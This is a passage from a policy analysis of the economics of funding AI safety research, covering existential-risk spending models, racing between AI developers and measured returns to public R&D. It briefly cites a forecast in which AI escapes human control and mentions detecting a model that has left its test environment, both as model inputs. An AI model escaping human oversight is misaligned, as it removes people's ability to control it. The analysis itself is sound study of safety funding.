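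The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but the sacrifice as a share of a ten-year period, so ten years of sacrifice count as one. If the sacrifice counts in full, the first dollar of mitigation in the baseline buys risk reduction worth about 42 cents, so optimal spending is zero. It is also zero in every other case in the table except the last, where it drops from 29.5% to about 5%. The random runs use the same condition, so their 8.1% average is also too high.

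Heavy spending can still be justified, but only if the risk is higher. With Jones's other baseline values, mitigation becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the survey's medians, the corrected optimum is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones's conclusion therefore still holds for someone who accepts the survey's estimates, but at a risk of 1% it holds only if safety spending is considerably more effective than Jones assumed.

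### Doubts about the price and the choice

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised the paper's boldness in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* but questioned most of its inputs. Covid deaths were easy to attribute and the cost of preventing them was well defined, whereas an AI catastrophe and the investment that would prevent it are both much vaguer. Climate change, on which the United States spends between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP, may be a better comparison. Lashkari also distrusts the survey, because people tend to give distorted answers about small probabilities and because critics object to who funded it and how it framed the questions. This matters more after the correction for units, because optimal spending is zero at a risk of 1% and very large at 5%.

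Lashkari also doubts that a country can choose its safety spending separately from its AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies build AI. Joshua Gans, another economist at the conference where Jones presented the paper, goes further in *i think we will be ok*, writing that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress drastically. If so, the main cost of mitigation would be forgone growth, which a research budget leaves out. Gans gives no evidence that this is the only known way, and many of the research programmes that funders now support are based on the assumption that there are others.

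In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) compares the value of life in Jones's model with what Americans actually pay to avoid extinction. The paper estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on deflecting asteroids, and that this cut the chance of one wiping out the US population over ten years by about 12 in a million. Spread over 340 million people, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a person ten years from now. The gap may arise because people mind extinction less than the sum of everyone's separate deaths, or because voters can't judge tiny probabilities. Chevalier accepts that Jones may still be right about what the country ought to spend. But very few countries pay for asteroid defence, even though it protects everybody, which suggests that raising hundreds of billions of dollars for AI safety would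 be hard.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more spending on prevention than governments now provide. Governments therefore don't need to appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future, as many arguments for preventing extinction do. Shulman and Thornley add that if the loss of future generations outweighed everything else, a government would have to impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would vote it out of office.

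They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within the next decade. They propose spending less than $400 billion over ten years on measures including prototype vaccines, monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research, and expect this to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

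A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of 9 billion people gives each American at least a five in nine chance of dying, so cutting the risk of one by 0.1 percentage points saves 181,500 American lives on average. At a low value of $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. If it all arrives after ten years and the discount rate is 7%, it is worth $646 billion today, or 1.6 times the cost. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of life of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit-cost ratio is over 20.

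They also expect this approach to prevent nearly as much extinction risk as a policy devoted to the distant future, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. For example, if an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting to spread, and a 10% chance of destroying civilisation if it does, the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first probability remove half a percentage point. An early warning system that then halves the second removes only a quarter of a point, although it would have removed half a point on its own.

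The 0.1-point estimate is the weak part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley claim that, across many worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They call this a low bar and admit that they lack the space for a full defence. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so an AI funder can't apply the ratio for the whole package to AI spending alone. The pandemic measures might provide most of the benefit, and Shulman and Thornley argue that those are worth funding just to prevent another Covid.

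### Cheaper lives in poor countries

A foundation can save a life for much less than $10 million. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the cost per life saved at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements and at an average of $5,500 for malaria nets funded by its grants from 2022 to 2024. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) recommended Jones's paper to an online forum in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), and a commenter replied that charities like these save lives about 2,000 times more cheaply.

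That ratio compares the $10 million Americans would pay to save one of their own with the $5,500 it costs to save a life with malaria nets. The $5,500 should instead be compared with the cost of saving a life through safety work. If Shulman and Thornley's package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 5 million people worldwide on average, at $80,000 each. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, the cost is $16,000 each. With Jones's baseline effectiveness, the cost is about $1.5 million, even if American spending protects all 8 billion people. Malaria nets save a life for less in all three cases, by a factor of about 3 in the 0.5-point case and more than 250 in Jones's.

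Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones wrote for policymakers, whose cost-benefit rules cover only their own citizens. That answers the objection for a British ministry but not for a foundation. A better reply is that a rich country could afford both the nets and the spending Jones recommends. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, so even if nets could prevent every death at $5,500 each, the total would be $3.3 billion, about 1% of Jones's recommended annual sum.

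But a foundation with $10 million doesn't face that limit, because GiveWell can use the money now. Spending $10 million on nets saves about 1,800 people. To save as many on average, a safety grant would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about one in 4.4 million. Counting future people would make the required reduction far smaller, but Jones set out to do without that argument, as did Shulman and Thornley.

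### A national budget and the next grant

Even if the United States should spend 1% of GDP on AI safety, it doesn't follow that the ministry's twenty small teams should get £10 million. The national total would cover every project worth funding, but any particular proposal might not be one of them.

In Jones's model, if total spending is below the optimum, the next dollar always buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. But this assumes that money goes to the best projects first and never does harm. Another commenter on the forum post pointed out that many people who work on AI risk accuse each other of making it worse, and feared that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world less safe than spending nothing. So the models support searching for good projects, but a funder still has to appraise each one.

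### Assumed effectiveness

Neither paper measures how much safety spending reduces risk. Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure implies roughly 20 times as much risk reduction per dollar as Jones's baseline, and their preferred figure about 100 times as much. That difference alone could decide whether a programme is worth funding. Jones's random runs don't resolve it, because they draw the effectiveness of spending uniformly from 0% to 99%. This assumes an average of about 50%, which no data support.

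Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate how much a society would pay to eliminate existential risk from AI. Even using the lowest of AI experts' risk estimates, they find it would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, permanently. The amount society would pay is an upper limit on a sensible research budget, since no research programme can guarantee safety.

The best reply is that the required effect may be very small. In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify". At $10 million per life, the spending would break even if it saved 10,000 American lives, which means lowering the risk to 340 million Americans by 0.003 percentage points, from 1% to 0.997%. Jones's baseline formula gives a reduction of only about 0.001 points for $100 billion, but it assumes that the first dollars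 are hardly more effective than later ones. In a young field with cheap opportunities left, the first $100 billion could easily achieve three times that reduction. It could also achieve much less, and the models contain no evidence about which is more likely.

### A fixed date of danger

In Jones's model, the danger comes at a date that the analyst chooses, and spending only lowers the probability that it kills everyone. Spending can't get a safety method ready sooner or change how fast AI makes people richer. Optimal spending is lower when the danger is 20 years away than when it is 10 years away, but spending can't delay the danger. Shulman and Thornley's package likewise buys a set reduction in risk over a decade.

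Lashkari sketches an alternative in which a country chooses its safety spending and its pace of AI development together in each period, as it learns how dangerous AI is. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, describes a risk that rises with the stock of dangerous capability and falls with the stock of defences. Mitigation can slow the growth of dangerous capability or build up defences. In this framework, safety research can raise the risk by speeding up capabilities, whereas in Jones's model more spending always lowers it.

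Jones's model doesn't account for when research delivers results, which is a practical problem for the ministry. Suppose two programmes cost the same, and one delivers a containment method in the second year while the other delivers an identical method in the ninth. The model adds up the spending over the decade and assigns both the same fall in risk. But if the dangerous system arrives in the fifth year, the second programme provides no protection for the next four years.

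## Economic models of the pace of safety and capability

Jones's model does not account for when a safety method arrives. To value the timing, an appraiser has to estimate the hazard in each year with and without the funding. This calculation is simple if nobody reacts to the research, but most of the formal literature studies cases where developers do react or where the research also speeds up capabilities.

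### What an earlier arrival is worth

Take a single year, t, with hazard h(t). Seen from today, the chance that the harm happens in that year is a little lower than h(t), because it may come sooner, so the appraiser multiplies h(t) by S(t), the chance of reaching year t without it. Multiplying again by the loss and by the discount factor, D(t), gives the present value of that year's expected loss. The appraiser does this for every year on both paths and takes the difference:

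V = Σ [h₀(t) − h₁(t)] × loss × S(t) × D(t)

The hazard is h₀ without the funding and h₁ with it. Using one S(t) for both paths is accurate enough when a grant changes the hazard only slightly. For a harm that can recur, such as a large cyberattack, S(t) is 1. For a harm that can happen only once, the estimate of the loss avoided should allow for the chance that the harm happens later anyway. In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord similarly values changes to the whole human future as the area between the original path and the altered one.

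In most years the two hazards are equal, so the bracketed term is zero. When funding makes a safeguard arrive earlier, the hazards differ only between the new arrival date and the old one.

In an illustrative example with invented numbers, a dangerous capability arrives in year 5 and its safeguard in year 7. Between those dates, there is a 0.5% chance each year of a £1 trillion loss. The ministry's £10 million has a 5% chance of bringing the safeguard forward by 0.1 year, or about five weeks.

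| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year in the exposed window | 0.5% × £1 trillion | £5 billion |
| Saving if the safeguard comes 0.1 year early | 0.1 × £5 billion | £500 million |
| Expected saving from the grant | 5% × £500 million | £25 million |
| After discounting at 3% for about seven years | × 0.814 | £20.4 million |
| After allowing for the harm having already happened | × 0.990 | £20.2 million |

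The benefit-cost ratio is about 2, but it is sensitive to errors in four guesses. The benefit is proportional to the hazard, the loss, the chance of success and the time gained, so if each guess is three times too high, the true ratio is 81 times lower, at about 0.025.

With a constant hazard, the length of the window between the capability and the safeguard hardly affects the benefit, because the grant removes only the window's last five weeks. If the safeguard were due in year 9 instead of year 7, the benefit would fall only from £20 million to £19 million. Whether there will be a window at all matters far more. If the safeguard was going to arrive before the capability, getting it five weeks sooner prevents no harm. An appraiser who thinks there is a 40% chance of that should cut the £20 million to £12 million.

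### Changing one assumption at a time

| Assumption | Expected benefit | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | £20 million | 2.0 |
| Success also brings the capability forward by 0.1 year | −£1.4 million | −0.1 |
| Hazard starts at zero and grows by 0.5 points for each year without a safeguard | £39 million | 3.9 |
| Hazard grows in the same way and the safeguard is due in year 9 | £73 million | 7.3 |
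| Success makes all later safety research 1.4% faster | £111 million | 11 |

If safety research also speeds up capabilities, so that success brings both the capability and the safeguard forward by five weeks, the period of danger between them starts sooner but lasts just as long. The weeks of danger added at the start are discounted less than the later weeks removed at the end, so the expected benefit becomes a small loss. A successful project that brings the safeguard forward by 36 days covers its cost only if it brings the capability forward by no more than about 17 days.

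That assumes the spillover happens only if the project succeeds, but a team can fail to build the safeguard and still publish a training technique that everyone adopts. If the capability arrives sooner whether or not the safeguard does, the programme is worthwhile only if the spillover is under 21 hours, because the harm is then certain while the benefit has only a 5% chance of happening. AI companies spend far more than £10 million a day on development, so few small grants would advance the whole frontier by a day, though one that produced a widely useful technique might.

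The next two rows cover a hazard that grows as capabilities pull further ahead of the methods for containing them. Total risk over two years is the same as in the original example, but more of it falls at the end, the part that an earlier safeguard removes. With a growing hazard, a longer window makes the grant more valuable. A funder who expects capabilities to pull further ahead therefore has a stronger case for accelerating safety research than one who expects a steady gap.

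In the last row, further dangerous capabilities arrive in years 8, 11 and 14, each with a safeguard due two years later. Suppose the grant has a 5% chance of making all safety research 1.4% faster. If it succeeds, the four safeguards arrive 0.10, 0.14, 0.19 and 0.23 years early. The gains accumulate, as they did for the lasting rise in the rate of progress described at the start. However, this requires the faster pace to last 16 years without capabilities speeding up as well, and a 1.4% change in the pace of a research field would be very hard to detect.

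### When developers spend the safety gain

The analysis so far assumes that developers don't respond. In 2022 Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled what happens when they do. According to Modeling Cooperation, which turned the model into an interactive web app, companies compete to build a risky technology. Each picks a point on a curve showing the best performance available at each level of safety, a version of the capability-safety frontier. A company that accepts more risk gets a better product if no disaster happens. A safety breakthrough, which everybody learns about, raises the whole curve.

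Suppose a company accepts a 2% chance of disaster from its current system, and a safety breakthrough cuts that to 1%. A rival can now release a much stronger system at the old 2% risk. The company has to follow or lose its customers, and soon both run the same risk as before, with stronger systems. Economists call this risk compensation. It usually cancels only part of a safety gain, as with seatbelts, but in this model competition can cancel all of it. In the worked example, the grant only just breaks even if developers offset half of the protection.

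The offset disappears when companies are already at what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary, where higher performance is prohibitively expensive. They can't trade the safety gain for more performance, so all of it goes into lower risk. The model therefore predicts that safety research helps most when companies care least about safety, because those companies are already pushing performance as far as it will go. For companies that hold back somewhat out of caution, small safety advances may achieve nothing, and only large ones reliably lower the risk.

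The model's main weakness is that it holds the boundary fixed. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that safety work might lead researchers to new technologies that push the boundary outwards, which would bring back some offsetting. No one knows how close real companies are to the boundary, either. Even full offsetting leaves customers with better products, although the people who would suffer from a disaster may not be the customers.

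Giving the money to the more careful developers doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) calculated the best strategies for competing developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. They found that subsidies for the safety-conscious developers did not reliably promote safety unless those developers were much more safety-conscious than their competitors. A plausible reason is that a subsidised company can spend part of its own budget on catching up.

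A more recent model, in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), suggests the opposite. Two firms each choose how fast to advance, while safety methods improve at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. No disaster can happen while the leading firm stays within what those methods can handle. Once it goes further, both firms face a risk of disaster that can grow as the leader gets further ahead of the methods, and a disaster would end both firms' profits.

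When safety progresses faster, firms in this model give up less growth by holding back, because they can grow more quickly without taking any risk. Suppose the hazard is the same however far capabilities are ahead of safety, and profits grow by 20% a year when both firms race at top speed. If safety advances at half that speed, the firms are jointly better off keeping pace with it whenever the hazard from racing exceeds 10% a year. That threshold falls to 2% if safety advances at 90% of top speed. But each firm would still like to pull ahead while the other holds back, and Fudenberg and Koh show that racing remains a possible outcome even when safety moves almost as fast as capabilities can.

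The two models probably disagree because they rest on different assumptions about risk. In Trager and his co-authors' model, extra performance always reduces safety to some degree, so a breakthrough makes risk-taking more attractive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have a zone in which they can grow without risk, and a breakthrough enlarges it. A technique that only makes accidents rarer seems closer to the first case, while one that reliably contains a whole class of systems seems closer to the second.

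If firms do release systems only as fast as safety allows, the hazard is already zero, so further safety research can't lower it. The research lets firms release better systems sooner, which benefits customers, but the formula for V would give a benefit of zero.

This model and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which also studies a race between rivals, both take the pace of safety as given, so neither can show how a grant would change it. Fudenberg and Koh's results do give a reason to fund research on verifying what a rival is doing. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found that if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. Verification research could therefore reduce the hazard without making any system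 safer in itself.

### Speeding up everything at once

The worked example makes spillovers look bad because it counts only harm. Some economists think that faster progress usually makes humanity safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a hazard rate, h(A), that depends only on the level of technology, A. Civilisation passes through each level once, so faster progress means less time at each. Cumulative risk is the hazard added up over time, X = ∫ h(A) dt, and the probability of never suffering an existential catastrophe is e^(−X). Acceleration lowers X if the world is on course to become ever safer. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that.

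They then add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the hazard. A poor society accepts risky technologies because it badly needs the extra income, whereas a rich one has more to lose and needs the income less. The hazard therefore rises at first and later falls, and growth makes the fall come sooner. Survival is possible only if an extra pound loses its value fast enough as people get richer. In the British discount rate formula, this means μ must be above 1, and Freeman and Groom's figure for Britain meets that condition.

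In a simulation where the planner follows the best policy and the hazard today is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

All of this depends heavily on the planner. In a 2019 forum thread on an earlier version of the model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that countries build dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* raises a problem specific to AI, which is that the spending on safety may never happen if systems' values become fixed before people recognise the danger.

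A more basic limit for a safety funder is that the result covers an acceleration of every technology that affects the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that it can fail when only some of them speed up. In their counterexample, technology raises the hazard, while safety tools and policies, on a separate schedule, reduce it in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², where t is time in years. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a year. If technology grows like the square root of (1 + t), the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.02, and humanity has a 98% chance of surviving forever. If technology grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard still falls, to about 0.1% a year after a century, but so slowly that the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe becomes certain.

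2PM's *Strategy* (2026), from a business publication, concludes from the paper that slowing technology usually makes civilisational failure more likely. That doesn't follow for AI capabilities on their own, since speeding them up without also speeding up safety tools can make failure more likely. A safety grant with no spillover to capabilities brings the safety tools forward without changing when the capabilities arrive.

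The case for speed is also weaker if the danger lies in developing a technology rather than in having it. If each experiment carries the same risk whenever it is run, running them all sooner leaves total risk unchanged. If experiments are riskier when many run at once, running them sooner can raise the total. A later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), describes a safest rate of growth, which is typically above zero and may easily be high. Up to that rate, faster growth raises consumption without adding to cumulative risk.

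*On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Ord, 2024), published by Forethought, argues that the value of speeding up progress depends on what brings humanity to an end. Suppose the quality of life starts at 50 and rises by one point a year for 100 years, after which humanity dies out. Moving all progress forward by a year skips the year at 50. If humanity's end has a fixed date, such as an asteroid impact, people get an extra year at 150, for a net gain of 100. If progress itself causes the end, perhaps through some fatal invention, the end also comes a year sooner, so the skipped year isn't replaced and the total falls by 50. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, but the historical benefits of progress can't settle whether advancing it is good overall.

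A funder faces a small version of this choice when a successful grant brings the capability and its safeguard forward together. The appraisal could count the benefits of having the capability 0.1 year earlier. If those benefits are worth more than about £2.6 billion a year, which is less than a thousandth of Britain's annual output, counting them would make the grant pay for itself. Most major AI capabilities would probably exceed that, so nearly any spillover could be made to look like a benefit. But if further progress leads to something worse than the harm in the example, the grant has brought that forward too. It seems wiser to report the harm avoided and the earlier economic benefits separately. A programme that passes only when the economic benefits are counted is hard to defend as safety research.

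### Changing the order of arrival

If some kinds of progress are dangerous and others protective, a funder can try to change the order in which they arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this differential technological development. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in their working paper *Differential technology development*, suggest it as a guide for government research budgets, philanthropy and regulation, particularly for AI and synthetic biology. They start from the fact that some technologies reduce the risks of others or can safely replace them. Governments already favour low-emission technologies on those grounds. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, cites an early example of the idea, the Mohists of ancient China, who taught defensive warfare to threatened cities in the hope of making attack impractical.

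This is a principle for choosing projects, not for estimating how much good they do. In the worked example, it means that a project's value depends on how far it moves the safeguard relative to the capability. A tool that detects when a model has left its test environment does little to make the next model more capable. A technique that helps agents follow long instructions without mistakes may improve a product's sales as much as its safety. Either could bring a safeguard forward by five weeks, but only the first would clearly be worth £10 million.

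In practice, nobody can be sure in advance which project is which. The technique for long instructions might turn out to be essential for containing agents, and the detection tool might teach developers something useful about training. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) advises funders to be more reluctant to support research that does harm as well as good. That is sensible, but it doesn't help much without an estimate of the harm. A project with some spillover can still be worth funding if it advances the safeguard much more, and a ban on all spillovers would probably exclude much of the work on real, capable models.

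A funder can also change whether safety or capability advances come first by slowing capability research. Hiring engineers away from that research to work on safety would speed up safety somewhat, and would also slow capability somewhat unless their former company replaces them.

### Safety knowledge as a stock

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has put several of these effects into one model. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, follows a leading AI company from the point at which AI can fully automate software engineering until it surpasses the best human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months. The company gives half of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. Its hazard at any moment is

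hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−K)

State hazard comes from keeping a model in use. It depends on how capable that model is, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model, and it depends on how far the company advances, not how fast. Adding 0.69 to K, the stock of safety knowledge, halves all later hazard, whichever model comes next, so research has a lasting effect instead of just ending one period of danger sooner.

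Gan takes the inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI escapes human control with a probability of 75% at full speed. Gan also assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with ordinary safety research continuing, would cut that probability to 40%. Together, these two figures imply that a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan says the results show what these judgements imply and are not estimates of the risk.

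If the company raises safety research from 5% to about 15% of its computing power, leaving its customers worse off, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it instead starts with over a third of its computing power on safety and then tapers off, with the same total loss to customers, the probability falls to 51%. Starting early works better because early knowledge protects against nearly everything that follows, and because customers lose less while computing power is scarcer and the models are weaker. When the initial probability is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%, so the cumulative hazard roughly halves in both cases.

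This supports funding safety research early, with two qualifications. First, in the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) assumes that knowledge never goes out of date and that a month of research is equally productive at every stage. Gan also considers the possibility that later research, done with better models, achieves more. Second, returns to computing power diminish quickly. Doubling the share of computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and using all of it for safety speeds up learning by a factor of 2.7.

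The source of the computing power also matters. In the main scenario, taking it from capability research removes 25% more hazard than taking the same amount from customers, because safety knowledge then has longer to accumulate before each new capability arrives. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models, so taking it from customers is better if they could later use the computing power freed up when capability research is finished. If they couldn't, some should come from capability research too. By Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went on something other than serving paying customers. If nearly all of that was research, capability research is the better source in either case.

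Gan also tested rules that a regulator would have to set before learning how safety research works. In the ten versions of the model without spillovers, not knowing this added at most 0.15 percentage points of risk at the main budget. When safety work might also advance capabilities, it added up to 5.9 points, even when customers could use all the freed computing power. The reason differs from the one in the worked example, because here a spillover reduces the delay that safety work causes, and a regulator who knew about it could demand more safety without making customers worse off. In both cases, finding out whether a line of research speeds up capabilities may be worth a good deal to a funder.

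With these inputs, if the ministry's grant had a 5% chance of giving the company 1.2 more months of safety knowledge before the 18 months begin, the expected saving on a £1 trillion loss would be about £1.8 billion before discounting, compared with £25 million in the worked example. Most of the gap comes from the hazard, since Gan's scenario has a 75% risk over 18 months and the worked example about 1% over two years. The model also measures safety knowledge in months of a leading company's entire safety effort, and £10 million might not buy one such month.

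Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard, as Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The paper considers a regulator who wants to cap the monthly hazard at about 5% across three companies while delaying no new capability by more than a year. By the end, safety knowledge must have cut the hazard by a factor of 57, which takes at least 17 months at the assumed productivity with every chip used for safety research. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no rule can meet both limits. The value of a grant is uncertain for the same reason. An extra month of safety knowledge at the start lowers a 75% risk by 3 percentage points at the assumed productivity, but by 0.3 points at a tenth of it.

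## Measured returns to past public research

Nobody has measured how productive AI safety research is, but economists have been measuring the returns to other research since the 1950s. They usually estimate several dollars of benefit for each dollar spent. These estimates are a fairly good guide to what £10 million would earn in ordinary science, but a much poorer guide to what it would achieve in AI safety.

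### One very successful crop

Hybrid corn, grown from seed produced by crossing inbred lines, yields more per acre than older varieties. Griliches (1958), in *Research Costs and Social Returns*, added up what governments and companies had spent to develop hybrid corn since 1910 and compared that with the value of the extra corn. By 1955, each dollar spent, including accumulated interest, had bought the equivalent of a permanent income of at least $7 a year, a return of at least 700% a year.

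At an interest rate of 10%, that is a benefit-cost ratio of about 70. The internal rate of return, the discount rate at which benefits equal costs, was much lower, at 35 to 40%, because researchers worked for two decades before farmers planted much of the seed. Griliches doubted that the internal rate was useful here, but according to *Recalibrating the reported returns to agricultural R&D* it became the main measure in later studies of farm research. A return of 40% in one study and a ratio of 70 in another can therefore describe the same project.

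The bigger problem is that the calculation covers only hybrid corn, one of the great successes of farm research, and leaves out the money spent on crops that farmers never planted. If nine equally expensive projects had failed for each one like hybrid corn, the ratio for all ten would be 7.

### All research at once

Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers avoid picking winners by treating the whole American economy as one case. (This is a different Jones from the one who modelled spending on existential risk.) Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, use a very short formula:

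benefit-cost ratio = (g / r) ÷ (x / y)

Here g is yearly growth in income per person, r is the discount rate, and x / y is the share of GDP spent on research and development. The formula is derived from a hypothetical country that stops all research for a year and then resumes the same projects. It would save one year's research budget, 2.7% of GDP in the American case. But it would reach every later level of productivity a year late, so it would be 1.8% poorer every year after that. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent loss of 1.8% is worth 36% of a year's GDP today. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a ratio of 13.3.

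So the best-known estimate of the return to research already measures the value of acceleration, namely the benefit of having the whole path of technology run one year earlier. It also accounts for failed projects, because the 2.7% includes their costs.

Jones and Summers then test whether 13.3 is too high. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest of the baseline:

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar of research |
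|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.3 |
| Benefits start after 6.5 years | $9.6 |
| Benefits start after 10 years | $8.1 |
| Benefits start after 20 years | $4.9 |
| A third of growth comes from added capital, not research | $8.9 |
| Net private investment counts as a cost of using the research | $5.3 |
| All investment that raises capital per worker counts as a cost | $4.0 |

The 6.5-year delay is an average. Product development, which makes up 63% of American research spending, pays off after about three years, applied research after six and basic research after 20. The capital rows matter because many ideas are useless until somebody builds them into a machine. A better microprocessor design, for example, doesn't raise productivity until a factory makes the chips.

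Other corrections raise the figure. Official statistics miss some improvements in products, GDP leaves out most of the value of longer and healthier lives, and foreigners benefit from American discoveries. Jones and Summers conclude that the return is very large under any plausible set of corrections, which seems right for research as a whole.

A national ministry should still be careful with the formula. Britain does a small part of the world's research, and if its laboratories closed for a year, its economy would keep growing from discoveries made elsewhere. Dividing British growth by British research spending would credit British scientists with much of what foreign scientists did. The same problem affects the American figure, though less severely.

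The formula also assumes that the field never makes up the lost year. That is reasonable when all research stops, because nobody is left to make the missing discoveries. It is less reasonable for a single grant, because another team will often reach the same result a few years later. The baseline ratio falls from 13.3 to about 3 if the rest of the field catches up after five years, and to just under 1 if it catches up after 18 months.

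### From the average dollar to the next one

Jones and Summers state that their ratio is an average over all research spending. A funder needs to know the marginal return, which is what the next dollar would earn. The marginal return is usually lower than the average, because funders support many of the best projects first and extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

How much lower the marginal return is depends on how quickly returns diminish. In modeling an AI company, Gan assumed that doubling the computing power for safety research speeds up learning by about a fifth. If all research behaved like that, the next dollar would earn roughly a quarter of the average, and the $9.6 in the table would become about $2.5. Gan's assumption covers one input at one kind of company, so the $2.5 only illustrates how far apart average and marginal returns can be.

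To measure the marginal return directly, researchers need cases where funding rose or fell for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was. Otherwise, a high measured return may only mean that officials gave more money to fields that were about to succeed anyway.

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and colleagues found chance variation in funding at the National Institutes of Health, which funds most American public medical research. Scientific panels score the applications, but separate institutes, mostly organised by disease, pay for them. Two equally good research areas can get different budgets because of how the scores happen to fall. They estimated in a 2019 paper that an extra $10 million for an area led to about 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. Roughly half of those patents concerned diseases other than the one funded.

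Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan studied Department of Energy grants to small firms. Some American states top up these federal awards and others don't, so some technologies received extra money only because of where the winning firms were based. Using this difference, Myers and Lanahan estimated in 2022 that for every patent the funded firms produced, others who benefited from the work produced three more, many of them in quite different technical fields.

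Both studies give more convincing evidence of cause and effect than a national average does, but they measure patents rather than benefits to society. A safety team that publishes a containment method for anyone to use would add nothing to the patent count. Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that results from one programme may not represent government research in general, and that the economy-wide average can't separate government research from private research.

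Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined all the significant changes in research appropriations for five major federal agencies since the Second World War. They used the history of each change to identify those that were not a response to the state of the economy, then tracked innovation and business productivity over many years. Increases in non-defence research funding raised both, though productivity rose only in the long run.

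The latest version of *The Returns to Government R&D*, from December 2025, estimates a return of 140 to 210%. The earlier range was 150 to 300%, but the main finding is unchanged. These are yearly returns on government research capital, which is the accumulated value of past research minus what has gone out of date. For example, if that capital equals 5% of annual output, and increasing it by 1% raises output by 0.1%, then an extra dollar of it adds $2 to output each year, a return of 200%.

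To convert this to a benefit-cost ratio, an appraiser has to assume how fast the knowledge goes out of date. If it loses 15% of its value a year and the discount rate is 3%, returns of 140 to 210% correspond to ratios of roughly 8 to 12. The true ratios would be lower because this conversion ignores the long wait for benefits. The estimate still gives some reason to think that the next dollar of non-defence research earns several times its cost.

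Defence research had no significant effect on productivity. ITIF (2024), an American technology policy think tank, reports the explanation that defence innovations often take a long time to reach the public. That may well be part of the reason, but the main purpose of defence research is to prevent or win wars, and productivity statistics do not record prevented wars.

### The five-year rule

When Congress set the energy research budget for fiscal year 2000, one of its subcommittees asked whether two decades of federal energy research had been worth the money. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, assembled a committee of experts to answer. The resulting report, *Energy Research at DOE* (2001), uses 39 case studies to answer the question for two Department of Energy programmes, energy efficiency and fossil fuels.

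Companies would probably have developed most of the attractive technologies eventually, so the committee did not want to credit the department with all the savings from them. It therefore adopted a five-year rule, described in the *Framework for the Study* chapter of the National Academies' report. If a technology reached the market in 1992 with public money, the committee assumed that it would have arrived in 1997 without that money.

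The committee first calculated the lifetime savings from all the equipment sold each year, net of its extra cost and compared with the next best technology available. It included equipment that it expected people to install by 2005. It then recalculated the savings with the technology's market share delayed by five years. The difference between the two totals was the benefit of the public programme.

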